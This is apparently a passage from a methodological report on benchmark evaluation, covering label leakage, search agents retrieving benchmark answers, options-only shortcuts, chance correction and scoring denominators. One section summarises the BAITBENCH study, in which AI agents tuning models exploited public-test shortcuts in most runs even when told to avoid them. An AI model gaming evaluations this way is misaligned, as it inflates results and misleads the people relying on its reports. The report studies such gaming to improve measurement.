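| Czech, form of decision | 56.3%, 45.8% | −15.5 pp | 26.0 pp | −4.2 pp |
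| Lithuanian, type of court | 48.8%, 25.1% | −14.8 pp | 27.2 pp | +0.9 pp |
| French, form of decision | 45.0%, 16.9% | −13.9 pp | 30.1 pp | −0.8 pp |

Eight of the nine models lost accuracy significantly on at least four of the six tasks. The largest loss was on the Dutch task, where Qwen3 32B fell from 99.8% to 52.3%, close to chance. The exception, Claude Sonnet 5, lost 4.2 points on the Czech task and barely changed on the others.

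The scan's score is a poor guide to which model scores depend on the leak. The scan solves 84% of the French court-type task, yet most models' scores there hardly depended on the names. On the Polish task, most models beat the scan by only a few points before masking. After masking, the scan fell to 33% while the models still scored 57% to 71%, which suggests that the models were not just looking up the label.

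Masking removed the names of the labels but left other clues. Every Dutch advisory opinion in the data comes from the Procurator General's office, and the models that still solved the Dutch task did so by using the office's name. A masked score is therefore an upper limit on what a model can do without such clues, and Sonnet 5's results don't prove that it understands the law better.

Some of the losses, however, come from formatting. Without the label name in the text, Claude Haiku 4.5 more often answered with several lines instead of one word (226 times on the Lithuanian task, up from 89), and the grader reads only the first line. An earlier release of the benchmark had a worse grading problem, which made models appear to learn from examples. The grader rejected answers with Czech accents. Three worked examples in the prompt raised measured accuracy on the Czech task by 35.8 points on average,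 presumably because they showed the models the unaccented spelling. With the grader fixed, the examples lowered accuracy by 1.9 points.

The leaked names also hid differences between models. On the Dutch task, the best and worst models were 0.6 points apart with the names in place and 47.6 points apart with them masked. Only two tasks had a clear winner with the names in place: Qwen3 235B on the French form of decision and Mistral Large 3 on the Lithuanian type of court. With the names masked, Sonnet 5 won both, by 8.8 and 7.1 points.

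Such a leak can hide real transfer or create a false sign of it. If the model already scores close to 100% by using the heading before source training, its score can barely rise even if the training helps. If it doesn't yet use the heading, training on French decisions could lead it to do so, and its score on Dutch decisions would then rise without any transfer of legal knowledge.

Some of these leaks are mistakes in data collection. The Lithuanian documents originally included a website header that gave the type of case. Deleting the header cut the scan's accuracy on that task from 75% to 49%. The name of a court, however, is part of its decision, so the benchmark can only report scores with and without it.

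### Answers found by search tools

An agent that can search the web may find the benchmark itself. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a Scale AI study, tested three of Perplexity's search agents on benchmarks including Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. For about 3% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the dataset, with its answers, from the site Hugging Face.

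HLE's developers restricted who could access their copy, but other users uploaded unrestricted ones. Some also removed the canary string, a marker that lets model developers recognise test data and keep it out of training.

One agent was about 20 points more accurate on the affected HLE questions than on the rest. The affected questions could have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by "approximately 15%".

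*Search-Time Data Contamination* doesn't say whether the 15% drop in accuracy is relative or in percentage points, and it shows the accuracies before and after only in a chart. If an agent had answered 40% of the affected questions correctly, a relative drop would leave 34% and a drop in points would leave 25%. The paper probably means percentage points, because it reports other accuracy differences this way, such as the 2.2% lead of OpenAI's o3 over o4-mini. The later conference abstract mentions the drop but leaves out the figure.

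A 15-point drop on 3.4% of the questions lowers the total HLE score by only half a point. But the team recognised a leak only if a web address contained "huggingface" and the benchmark's name, so they missed copies on other sites. Scores on HLE and on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, fell when the team limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release. Later pages probably raised the scores, though some may have contained legitimate information.

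Search date limits are unreliable. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested them in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using forecasting questions about events with known outcomes. Even with the search restricted to earlier dates, at least one retrieved page directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

Forecasts made with pages that leaked the outcome had a Brier score of 0.10, against 0.24 without leaks. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gets 0.25, so nearly all of the apparent skill came from the leak.

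Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked beyond Hugging Face. They distinguish three kinds of leak, with a detector for each:

- **Benchmark metadata.** The search results include addresses of dataset hosts, exam sites or the benchmark itself. A pattern search over the addresses finds these.
- **Question context.** A page contains the wording of the question without its answer. The detector measures the longest string that the page and the question share, as a fraction of the question's length.
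- **Explicit answer.** A page contains both the question and the answer. A language model judges this. On one benchmark it caught 83% of the cases that people had found, with no false alarms.

In a test on six medical benchmarks, the open agent Tongyi Deep Research retrieved the answers to 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, and under 3% of those in MedQA. But Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, so the leak rate depends heavily on the agent. Han and colleagues had found that Google's search agent almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face, and checking only that site would have missed most of these leaks.

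The abstract says that leaks inflate performance by up to 4%. This figure matches a comparison on 149 HLE questions, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the questions without benchmark-related addresses in the search results. That difference of 4 percentage points can't all come from leaked answers, because the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could add 2 points at most. The same comparison gives −3 points for MedMCQA, the benchmark with the most leaks. Questions with and without such addresses evidently differ in difficulty, as Han and colleagues had worried.

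A better estimate of the leaked answers' effect on the MedMCQA score compares two groups of questions. The agent got about 95% right when the answer had leaked, and 84% when the search results contained benchmark-related addresses but no further leak. If it would otherwise have done equally well on both groups, the leaked answers added between 2 and 3 points to its total score. The agent can still get a question wrong when the answer has leaked. On MedXpertQA, a harder benchmark, it answered only 16 of 22 such questions correctly.

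Leaked labels can undermine a transfer claim if source training changes how an agent searches. An agent trained to search more persistently will find more pages containing the test answers, and its target score will rise even if it reasons no better. The team should save every query and retrieved page, and count leaked answers before and after training. It can then rerun the affected questions with the leaking sites blocked, as Han and colleagues did. A fixed collection of pages, checked in advance for the test questions, is safer than blocking sites one at a time.

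### Answers in another model's reasoning

Researchers sometimes measure whether one model's work helps another model. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) studies how useful a strong model's reasoning trace is to a weaker model, for example one that has to check the strong model's work. A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer.

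They give the weak model the beginning of a trace, let it finish the problem, and repeat this with longer and longer beginnings. If μ(x) is the weak models' accuracy after seeing the first x% of a trace, their main measure is the average over the set X of lengths, from 2% to 100% in steps of 2:

transfer utility = (1/|X|) · Σ μ(x)

The weak model is not trained here, so this is transfer in a looser sense than elsewhere, but a leak can produce a false sign of it in the same way. A trace that opens with "the answer is 5" would score very high because the weak model only has to copy the number.

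To check for this, Roytburg and colleagues found where each trace first states the correct answer and used only beginnings that stop before that point. They then ranked the 12 strong models again. The new ranking agreed fairly well with the old one, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 and a range of 0.61 to 0.92 across individual comparisons. Among 12 models, a correlation of 0.84 means a model typically moves about two places, and 0.61 means about three.

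So stated answers don't explain most of the ranking. But a rank correlation doesn't measure how far the scores fell. If copying had added 30 points to every strong model's score, removing it would not change the ranking. Supporting the claim that traces help weak models therefore requires the scores from before and after the cut, along with the weak model's accuracy without a trace.

Removing the stated answer may also leave hints that are almost as good. A trace can rule out three of four options without naming the fourth, or stop one subtraction short of the result. Giving the weak model only the sentence with the answer is one way to estimate the effect of copying. If the model does as well with that sentence as with the full trace, the reasoning added nothing. The same test works for notes that an agent writes for its successor, like those in Zhou and colleagues' business tasks.

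### Target labels in model selection

Teams usually train several versions of a model, with different learning rates or stopping points, and report the best one. If they use target labels to choose it, those labels have influenced the result even though the model never trained on them.

*WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) shows how large the effect can be, using an artificial dataset called Spurious-Fourier. Each signal combines a slow wave (2 or 4 Hz) with a fast wave (7 or 9 Hz), and the model has to assign it to one of two classes. The fast wave indicates the right class 75% of the time in all the data. The slow wave is a shortcut that indicates the right class 80% of the time in one group of source data and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the target data.

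For each training method, the team trained 20 models with randomly chosen settings. It picked one model by accuracy on held-out source data and one by accuracy on part of the target data, and repeated the whole search three times. The table shows the picked models' accuracy on target items that were not used to pick them.

| Training method | Chosen on source data | Chosen on target data |
|---|---|---|
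| Standard training | 9.91% | 12.07% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 10.30% | 58.82% |
| VREx | 10.36% | 63.69% |

The second and third methods are designed to discourage shortcuts. Invariant risk minimization favours features for which the same final classifier works best in every group of source data, and VREx penalises differences in error between the groups.

A model that avoids the shortcut gets 75% right on the source data, while a model that follows the slow wave gets about 85%, so selecting the first model requires target labels. Choosing among 20 models conveys at most log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, of information about these labels, yet it raised the accuracy of invariant risk minimization by 48.5 points.

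The 58.82% is a fair estimate of the chosen model's accuracy on the target, since the team tested it on separate items. But it would be wrong to report it as the result of training on source data alone, because someone with only source data would end up with the model that scores 10.30%.

The improvement also means less than it seems to. A model that had learned nothing would score 50% on this task by guessing, 40 points more than one that follows the shortcut. On the two video datasets that Gagnon-Audet and colleagues built on the same principle, invariant risk minimization reached 52.74% and 50.65% when they selected models using target data. Selecting with target labels may just have favored models that had learned very little.

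Target labels helped much less on five real datasets, including sleep recordings and sign language videos, where they raised the average accuracy of standard training from 66.4% to 68.3%. Shortcuts in real data are rarely as one-sided as the slow wave, so the model that scores best on source data is more often the best on target data too.

Choosing a model version and reporting its score on the same target items adds a second error, because the best score is partly luck. Suppose the invented team trained 20 versions of its model, each with a true accuracy of 60% on science questions. On 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about 5 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 69% on average. Real versions of one model tend to miss the same questions, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

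Target validation is legitimate for some purposes. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues rule it out as a practical way to select a model for data it has never seen, but use it to diagnose training methods. The target validation results in their table show that standard training produced no good model in 20 attempts, while the other two methods produced better models that couldn't be identified from source data. Target validation is also reasonable if labelled target data will be available when people use the model. The team should then report how many target labels it used, let the untrained model use them in the same way (for example to choose its prompt), and test both models on other items.

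AI agents increasingly do this kind of tuning, and they often overfit to the test labels or exploit other leaks. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave seven agents three artificial prediction tasks and a public test set on which they could score their attempts repeatedly. Each task had a shortcut that worked on the public test but not on a hidden one. In the first, rows from the same source, such as one user or device, appeared in both the training data and the public test. The value to predict was

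y = (a part that depends on the features) + (an offset for that user) + noise

In the first task, an agent could look up a user's offset in the training data, but this didn't help with the hidden test, where the users were new. The second task had near-copies of training rows in the public test. The third had random labels, so only fitting the public labels could consistently raise the score above 50%.

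AI judges found that the final solution exploited the shortcut in 57% of runs, ranging from 83% for the shared users to 16% for the random labels. Telling the agents to avoid such shortcuts lowered the overall rate only from 60% to 54%. The hidden test was more useful. When the agents had to predict a class, the typical exploiting run scored 25 points lower on it than on the public test, while other runs scored half a point lower. The judges saw the hidden scores when they classified the runs, which partly explains the size of this gap. A team that lets an agent tune its model should hold out some target items that neither the team nor the agent can score against until the end.

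### "Label leakage" in relational transfer learning

Research on relational databases, which store data in linked tables, uses "label leakage" for a different problem. In *Task Scarcity and Label Leakage in Relational Transfer Learning* (Azevedo, Loures and Correa, 2026), the term means that a model's internal representation absorbs features that predict the source label but don't help with other tasks. No target labels reach the model, and the leakage makes transfer worse rather than making it look better than it is.

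They try to prevent this during training. A second predictor learns to guess the source label from the representation. If g is the gradient that would improve the main prediction and a is the gradient that would improve the second predictor's guess, they train with

g′ = g − ((g·a) / (a·a))·a

which removes the part of g that points along a.

The method raised AUC, where 0.5 is guessing, from 0.486 to 0.631 on average for transfer to another task in the same database, but lowered it from 0.611 to 0.544 for transfer to other databases. It may remove features that are useful across databases, or weaken training where the model already performed poorly.

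In one case, AUC rose from 0.219 to 0.829. At 0.219, the model ranked the items mostly in the wrong order, and reversing its ranking would have given 0.781. It had therefore learned something relevant but applied it in reverse, which is different from the collapse towards random performance that the paper describes.

The study also has a leak through model selection. Azevedo and colleagues chose the network's depth, width and other settings using scores on two of the ten within-database transfer tasks they report. They tuned with their method switched on, so the settings may favour it over the ordinary training they compare it with. The two tasks don't inflate the average directly, since the other eight still average 0.62 with the method. But a fair comparison would tune both versions equally and on other tasks.

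## Checking whether the target metric is too easy

Even without leaked labels, a model can get a high target score if the scoring rule is too lenient. To judge a score of 70%, a team has to know what a model could score without doing the task.

### Guessing and the chance correction

On a four-option question, blind guessing is right a quarter of the time. If a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest with success rate c, its accuracy is

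a = k + (1 − k)·c

Solving for k gives the chance-corrected score:

k = (a − c) / (1 − c)

An accuracy of 40% with four options becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20, so the model can answer perhaps a fifth of the questions without guessing. This assumes that it picks at random from all four options on the rest. A model that can always rule out two wrong options, but has to pick at random between the other two, scores 50% on average, or 0.33 after correction.

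The invented team's science score rose from 55 to 70 out of 100, or from 0.40 to 0.60 after correcting for guessing. The corrected gain looks larger because the correction divides every difference by 0.75. Subtracting the no-source baseline already removes the points from guessing, provided both models guess equally well. So the correction won't expose a spurious gain, but it helps when reading a single score or comparing tests with different chance rates.

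Some benchmarks mix questions with different numbers of options. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, corrects the score on each of these questions for the chance of guessing correctly. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as −1/(K − 1), where K is the number of options. The difference between right and wrong is 2 points with two options and 1.11 with ten, so a two-option question gets almost twice the weight of a ten-option one, even though it is easier to guess.

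### Always giving the commonest label

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patients in a target dataset are healthy and the other 100 are sick. A classifier that calls everyone healthy is 90% accurate. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each label, is only 50%, the same as expected from random guessing.

| Classifier | Healthy patients right | Ill patients right | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
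|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everyone healthy | 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 90% | 50% |
| Detects some illness | 840 of 900 | 60 of 100 | 90% | 77% |

The chance correction only helps here with the right value of c. Setting c to 0.5 because there are two labels turns 90% into an impressive 0.80, but setting c to 0.9, the score for always giving the most common label, reduces the corrected score to zero.

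Accuracy proved too easy a metric when *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models find writing errors in exam questions. In a set of 4,123 human judgments, always answering "not flawed" was right 93% of the time. The open model Gemma-3 27B also got 93%, while GPT-5 got 87%, so accuracy alone would have favoured Gemma, which hardly ever found an error. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected from how often the model and the humans use each label. Gemma's kappa was 0.02 and GPT-5's was 0.30.

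### Rules that need no model

A simple rule can do much better than guessing. WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that the longest option was correct in 42% of its questions, and that options such as "All of the above" were usually correct. The keyword scan of court decisions in Multi-Legal-Bench is another example of such a rule.

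A small trained classifier can combine several clues. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) cites a decision tree that scored almost 80% on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, without reading the questions.

In the invented science test, always choosing the longest option would score 90, above the tuned model's 70. If the team had tried this rule first, they would have had evidence of the shortcut before rewording any options.

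### Models shown only the options

Simple rules miss subtler clues, so researchers also show a model the options without the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tuned Qwen3-4B to pick the correct option from the options alone, then tested it on held-out items. The last column of the table shows their results after the chance correction.

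| Benchmark | Options | Accuracy without the question | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 39% | 0.19 |
| SuperGPQA, graduate-level questions | 10 | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 10 | 41% | 0.34 |
| MMMU-Pro, questions about images | 10 | 51% | 0.46 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 83% | 0.66 |
| HellaSwag, everyday situations to continue | 4 | 87% | 0.83 |
| GoldenSwag, a cleaned version of HellaSwag | 4 | 93% | 0.91 |

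MMLU-Pro's developers used a language model to write extra wrong options. This lowered the chance rate from 25% to 10% but seems to have made the right option easier to recognise. GoldenSwag's developers had tried to remove this weakness from HellaSwag, but the tuned model did even better on their version.

These scores measure how much a model can learn from the options, which is more than an ordinary model uses. Before tuning, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro without the question. A model that can use such clues may not do so when it also has the question. Still, tuning raised the score by 18 points without teaching the model to answer any questions.

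Larger models often do well when given only the answer options, without any such tuning. In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 open models on six benchmarks. InternLM-2.5-7B scored 74.9% on HellaSwag without the question and 89.2% with it, and Qwen2-72B scored 48.8% on MMLU without the question. In subjects like algebra and logic, where the options are all numbers or all "true" and "false", every model scored close to chance. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) found that GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC's school science questions when given only the options.

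### Whether this success is a flaw

A model may be using real knowledge when it answers a multiple-choice question from the options alone. If the options are motor oil, medicine, Styrofoam plates and a soda can, the question is probably about recycling, and someone who works this out has the knowledge the question was meant to test.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger sorted 180 reasoning traces from ARC by strategy. In some, the model relied on shallow clues, such as choosing the only number with a 5 in it. More often, it recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the missing question. Its guesses matched the real question 83% of the time when it answered correctly, compared with 9% when it answered incorrectly. The researchers say this is only soft evidence, because a trace may not show how the model actually chose its answer.

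*BenchMarker* addresses this objection by counting a question as having a shortcut only if strong models can answer it from the options alone but fail to infer what the question was. On TruthfulQA, this cut the share of suspect questions from 83% to 6%. Removing the flagged questions from 12 benchmarks did not change the ranking of ten models.

However, a model can also appear to infer a question that it actually remembers, and Balepur and colleagues found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online. Cao and colleagues think contamination is the main reason models succeed without seeing the question. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on test items from 15 MMLU subjects, and its accuracy from options alone rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on those subjects and from 27.7% to 36.5% on 15 others. They also replaced each question's wrong options with wrong options from other questions in the same subject, which lowered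 Qwen2-72B's MMLU score from 48.8% to 35.3%.

The training experiment shows that contamination can produce the effect. The replacement experiment doesn't separate memory from inference, because replacing the wrong options also removes the common theme that a model could use to infer the question. Contamination can hardly explain one result in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7% on WMDP-Bio from the options alone, the highest of three models, although its training data reportedly end three months before WMDP's release.

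To check a claim of transfer, the team can leave this question open and run the options-only test before and after source training. If the options-only score rises as much as the normal score, the gain probably doesn't come from better understanding of the questions. The invented model chose answers by option length on about 10% of questions before tuning and 40% afterwards. If it does the same when it sees only the options, and guesses on the rest, its options-only score rises from about 32 to 51.

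Chat models sometimes refuse to answer when there is no question. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) avoids this with a shuffled-question control, which pairs each question with another question's options. A model that relies on the question should then score at chance level.

A team can also drop the questions that models answer correctly from the options alone. *Deep Ignorance* removed 405 of WMDP-Bio's 1,273 questions because all three models tested this way got them right. If the models had guessed at random and independently, all three would have been right on only about 20. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.4% on the full set and 64.6% on the remaining questions. The removed questions were probably also easier in other ways, which would make this difference overstate the effect of shortcuts.

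### Taking the options away

Raman and colleagues tested 27 models with and without the answer options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when given the options before reasoning.

Guessing explains part of the gap between a model's scores with and without answer options. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly without options and guesses among four options on the rest, it should score 0.60 + 0.40 · 0.25 = 70%. If its multiple-choice score is 90%, the other 20 points must come from using the options in some other way. For example, it could calculate an answer and pick the nearest option, but this accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them.

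Some of the gap may come from the grader, a program that failed any free answer containing a number that was wrong at the precision the model had given. Multiple-choice scores were still a good indicator of free-answer performance when the models did all their reasoning before seeing the options. This is easy to arrange for models that can answer without further reasoning.

### Lenient and strict scoring

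Many programming benchmarks count a task as solved if any of n attempts passes. A model that succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts then scores 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Other tests split a task into n parts and give credit only if all are right, so a model that gets a fraction p of the parts right scores pⁿ. The next table shows how these rules enlarge or reduce a change in ability, assuming that all items are equally hard and that attempts and parts are independent.

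| Scoring rule | Ability before and after | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Any of 10 attempts right | 5%, 10% | 40%, 65% |
| Any of 10 attempts right | 60%, 80% | 100%, 100% |
| All of 5 parts right | 80%, 90% | 33%, 59% |
| All of 5 parts right | 30%, 50% | 0.2%, 3% |
| Grader accepts 30% of wrong answers | 40%, 50% | 58%, 65% |

With any-of-ten scoring, the 5-point improvement in the first row looks like a 25-point gain, and the 20-point improvement in the second row disappears. This scoring is useless for multiple-choice questions, since guessing at random among four options would score 94%.

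Stricter scoring reduces the score a model can get by guessing. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) turned each five-option question into five yes-or-no questions and required all five answers to be right, which cut the chance rate from 20% to about 3%. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks* (2025) instead asks the same question repeatedly. With five options, a model that guesses at random has about a one in ten million chance of being right ten times out of ten. But repetition doesn't protect against shortcuts, because a model that always picks the longest option will be as consistent as one that knows the answer.

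Partial credit raises the score a model can get by guessing, and this often goes unnoticed. *FactoryBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of industrial machines, has questions with four true-or-false parts worth a quarter of a point each. Random guessing on these questions scores 0.5 on average.

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tried several scoring rules from education on 31 models. Under one rule, the model keeps answering until it is right. With four options, it gets 1 point if it is right on the first attempt, 2/3 on the second, 1/3 on the third and nothing on the fourth, so blind guessing averages 0.5. The small model Command R7B scored 62.7% on MMLU under ordinary scoring and 66.3% under this rule. Correcting for chance reduces these scores to 0.50 and 0.33.

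Negative marking builds the correction for chance into the score. On a four-option question, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1/3, and abstaining earns 0. If the model never abstains, its average score per question equals its chance-corrected accuracy. Measured scores on MMLU are close to the corrected accuracies. GPT-5 scored 0.920 with negative marking, and correcting its ordinary accuracy for chance gives 0.917. For Command R7B, the two figures are 0.511 and 0.503.

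A tolerant grader raises low scores the most. If it accepts all correct answers and a fraction f of wrong ones, a model with true accuracy p scores p + (1 − p)·f. When f is constant, measured improvements are smaller than real ones, as in the last row of the table. But source training may also make wrong answers more convincing, which would raise f. If f rises from 10% to 30% while true accuracy stays at 40%, the score rises from 46% to 58%.

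Language models that grade without a reference answer are prone to marking wrong answers as correct. In Chandak and colleagues' tests on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, this accounted for more than 80% of the mistakes by strong judges. On difficult mathematics problems, giving DeepSeek-V3 the reference answer raised its agreement with a rule-based grader from 0.72 to 0.98, on a scale where 0 is chance. The researchers did not test whether a model could get undeserved credit from a grader that has the reference answer, for example by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

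### Points for the answer format

A grader that can't read an answer usually counts it as wrong. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems but puts its answer in the required form only 70% of the time. It scores 42%. If source training raises the share of readable answers to 95%, the score rises to 57%, a gain of 15 points with no improvement in problem-solving. The team can check for this by reporting the share of unreadable answers and the accuracy on readable ones. That accuracy can still mislead if the model fails to finish its answer mainly on hard problems.

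Qwen2.5-Math's 20-point loss from an unfamiliar chat template was a format effect of this size. In *Check The Scoreboard*, rephrasing the instructions lowered the ARC score of Llama 3.1 70B from 88.5% to 76.8% and raised that of Llama 3.1 405B from 86.3% to 91.4%. When the prompt asked for a probability for each option, the 70B model scored exactly zero. It almost certainly failed to produce the requested format, since it usually chose the right option under the other prompts.

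Practice with a format doesn't always help much. *Deep Ignorance* tuned two models on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, which raised their scores on the reduced WMDP-Bio set by 2 points and lowered their MMLU scores by 2 to 3 points. Both models had already seen many multiple-choice questions in pretraining, unlike the older models that gained a lot from practice in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study.

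All-or-nothing grading can also exaggerate a small change. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) points out that when evaluators score a base model by its most probable option, a steady rise in the correct option's probability doesn't improve the score until that option overtakes the others. In an extreme case, the correct option has a probability of 34% on every item and the most probable wrong option has 36%, so swapping the two figures raises accuracy from 0 to 100%. Reporting the average log-probability of the correct answer as well would show how little had changed.

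### Comparing different targets

Teams often test one model on several targets and conclude that it transfers best to the one with the highest accuracy. That ranking favours targets with few classes or one very common label. The table shows an invented example and two ways of adjusting the scores.

| Target | Floor c | Accuracy a | (a − c)/(1 − c) | (a − c)/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 classes, 90% of items in one | 90% | 92% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
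| 2 equal classes | 50% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| 10 equal classes | 10% | 70% | 0.67 | 6 |
| 100 equal classes | 1% | 55% | 0.55 | 54 |

By raw accuracy the unbalanced target comes first, and by the usual correction it comes last.

For some time, researchers made this mistake when evaluating transferability metrics, which are meant to predict, before any tuning, how well a pretrained model will do on a target. They judged the metrics by their correlation with raw accuracy, which tends to be higher on targets with fewer or less balanced classes. *Newer is not always better* (Ibrahim, Ponomareva and Mazumder, 2021) showed that three of the metrics, including LEEP, also gave higher values to these targets. A metric could therefore look good just by reflecting the number of classes.

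Ibrahim and colleagues made 50 targets with between 2 and 100 classes from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images. They replaced raw accuracy with "relative accuracy", defined in the table's last column. LEEP's correlation with it was −0.95 for both image models they tested. Their improved version of the H-score, an older metric, had correlations of 0.97 and 0.98.

The problem is real, but relative accuracy overcorrects for it. It can't exceed 1 with two classes but can reach 99 with a hundred, so it strongly favours targets with many classes. The H-score has a similar bias, because its maximum is the number of classes minus one. The number of classes therefore probably explains part of the H-score's high correlation and part of LEEP's negative one. Dividing by 1 − c would have been a fairer test.

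No formula makes such targets fully comparable. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) asked the same questions with between 2 and 35 options and found that accuracy fell at different rates for different models. Two models can therefore score the same with four options and differently with ten, even after correction. Where possible, a team should give its targets the same number of options and balance the labels.

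Saturation causes the opposite problem, because an untrained model that scores 96% has little room to show a gain. Changing the format sometimes makes a saturated test useful again. When Chandak and colleagues removed the answer options from GPQA-Diamond, scores fell by more than 20%, the best model they tested got about 60%, and the models' ranking changed. This works only for questions that are specific enough to answer without options, and keeping only those cut their datasets by more than half.

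*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) keeps the answer options but pools them across several questions. With five questions of four options each, the model chooses from 20 options for each question, so its chance of guessing correctly drops from 25% to 5%. A model that recognises the right answer will still choose it, but one that had picked the least implausible of four may now prefer an option from another question. The paper calls the resulting drop in accuracy "elimination credit". If this drop is larger after source training, part of the multiple-choice gain came from getting better at ruling out the original wrong options.

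## Reporting source and target results with separate denominators

A team that has run all these checks has a dozen or more scores to reduce to a few figures. Almost all of these figures are fractions, so they depend on their denominators. For an accuracy, the denominator is the set of items counted, such as 100 science questions. For a ratio between scores, it is a reference score, such as the accuracy of a model trained on the target. Changing either denominator can make a result look much better or worse even when the model's answers stay the same.

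### Pooled scores and averages

In the invented example, a pooled accuracy of 86% hid a target accuracy of 70%. Averaging the two tests' percentages gives 80%. This average doesn't depend on how many items each test has, but it still isn't the model's accuracy on either task.

An average over several targets can be just as misleading. Zhang and colleagues tested a model on programming problems at four increasing distances from its training problems, and summarise each method by its average gain over the four. When they put a solved training problem in the prompt, the untrained model gained 33 points on the same problem in C++ and 35 on the same problem with a new story, but lost 7 on problems from the same category and 12 on unrelated ones. The average change is a gain of 12 points (the paper prints 10), which looks like a moderate benefit at all four distances.

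Averages can also hide a group of items on which the model does badly. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a model to recognise toxic comments as part of *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with natural shifts. The model was 92.2% accurate on average but only 56.0% accurate on the worst of 16 groups, defined by the demographics that comments mention.

### Items removed as leaked

Many teams delete leaked items and recalculate the score over the rest. If a model has accuracy a on all N items and accuracy a_L on the L items that leaked, its accuracy on the remaining items is

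(N·a − L·a_L) / (N − L)

Removing leaked items lowers a model's score only if the model did better on those items than on the others. Removing items on which the model did worse raises its score, whether or not they leaked.

In *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) deleted suspected leaks from the MMLU knowledge test in two ways, with opposite effects. Their detector prompts a model to write out each answer option after seeing the question and the options before it. It flags the question if the model closely reproduces at least one of the four options.

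They first deleted every question that at least one model had both reproduced and answered correctly. This removed 6,547 of the 14,042 questions, and every model's score fell. Then they deleted all flagged questions regardless of the answers. Some models' scores rose, and GPT-4o moved slightly ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash. (An appendix states that every model's score rose.)

The fall is weak evidence of leakage, because the first rule deletes only the flagged questions that models got right. Suppose a model guesses on 1,000 four-option questions and gets 250 right, and a faulty detector flags 400 questions, including 100 that the model got right. Deleting those 100 leaves 150 correct out of 900, or 17%, which is below chance although nothing leaked. Deleting all 400 leaves 150 correct out of 600, which is still 25%.

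Hidayat and colleagues explain the rise by noting that models got some leaked questions wrong. But by the formula, deleting questions raises a model's score only if it did worse on them than on the rest. This may well have happened with the weaker models. DeepSeek-7B, for example, answered only 39% of flagged questions correctly.

The detector also seems to flag many questions that haven't leaked. In a controlled test, Hidayat and colleagues trained each of four models on 300 of 600 MMLU questions. The precision and recall they report imply that the detector flagged between 25% and 41% of the other 300. A model can easily reproduce stock answer options such as "True, False" without having seen the question. Many of the 6,547 deleted questions may therefore have been clean.

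*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats a benchmark score as an average over the difficulties of its items, so deleting items changes what the score measures, even if a perfect detector selected them. The paper also proves that if a model improves only within a band of difficulty no wider than the largest gap between neighbouring items, no test can reliably detect the improvement, however often evaluators repeat it. Deleting items can widen that gap.

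A team should fix its list of excluded items before looking at the answers, and exclude the same items for every version of the model. It should publish the scores with and without those items. Counting leaked items as wrong, as the Anti-Hack score does, keeps the denominator fixed but gives only a lower bound on accuracy.

### Missing attempts

An agent's attempt sometimes ends without a score, for instance because the software crashes. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at each of 100 tasks. On the 50 easy tasks, it finishes every attempt and passes 90% of them. On the 50 hard tasks, half of its attempts crash, and it passes 40% of the rest.

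| Treatment of the crashes | Calculation | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out and pool the other attempts | 220 of 300 | 73% |
| Leave them out and average within each task first | half at 90%, half at 40% | 65% |
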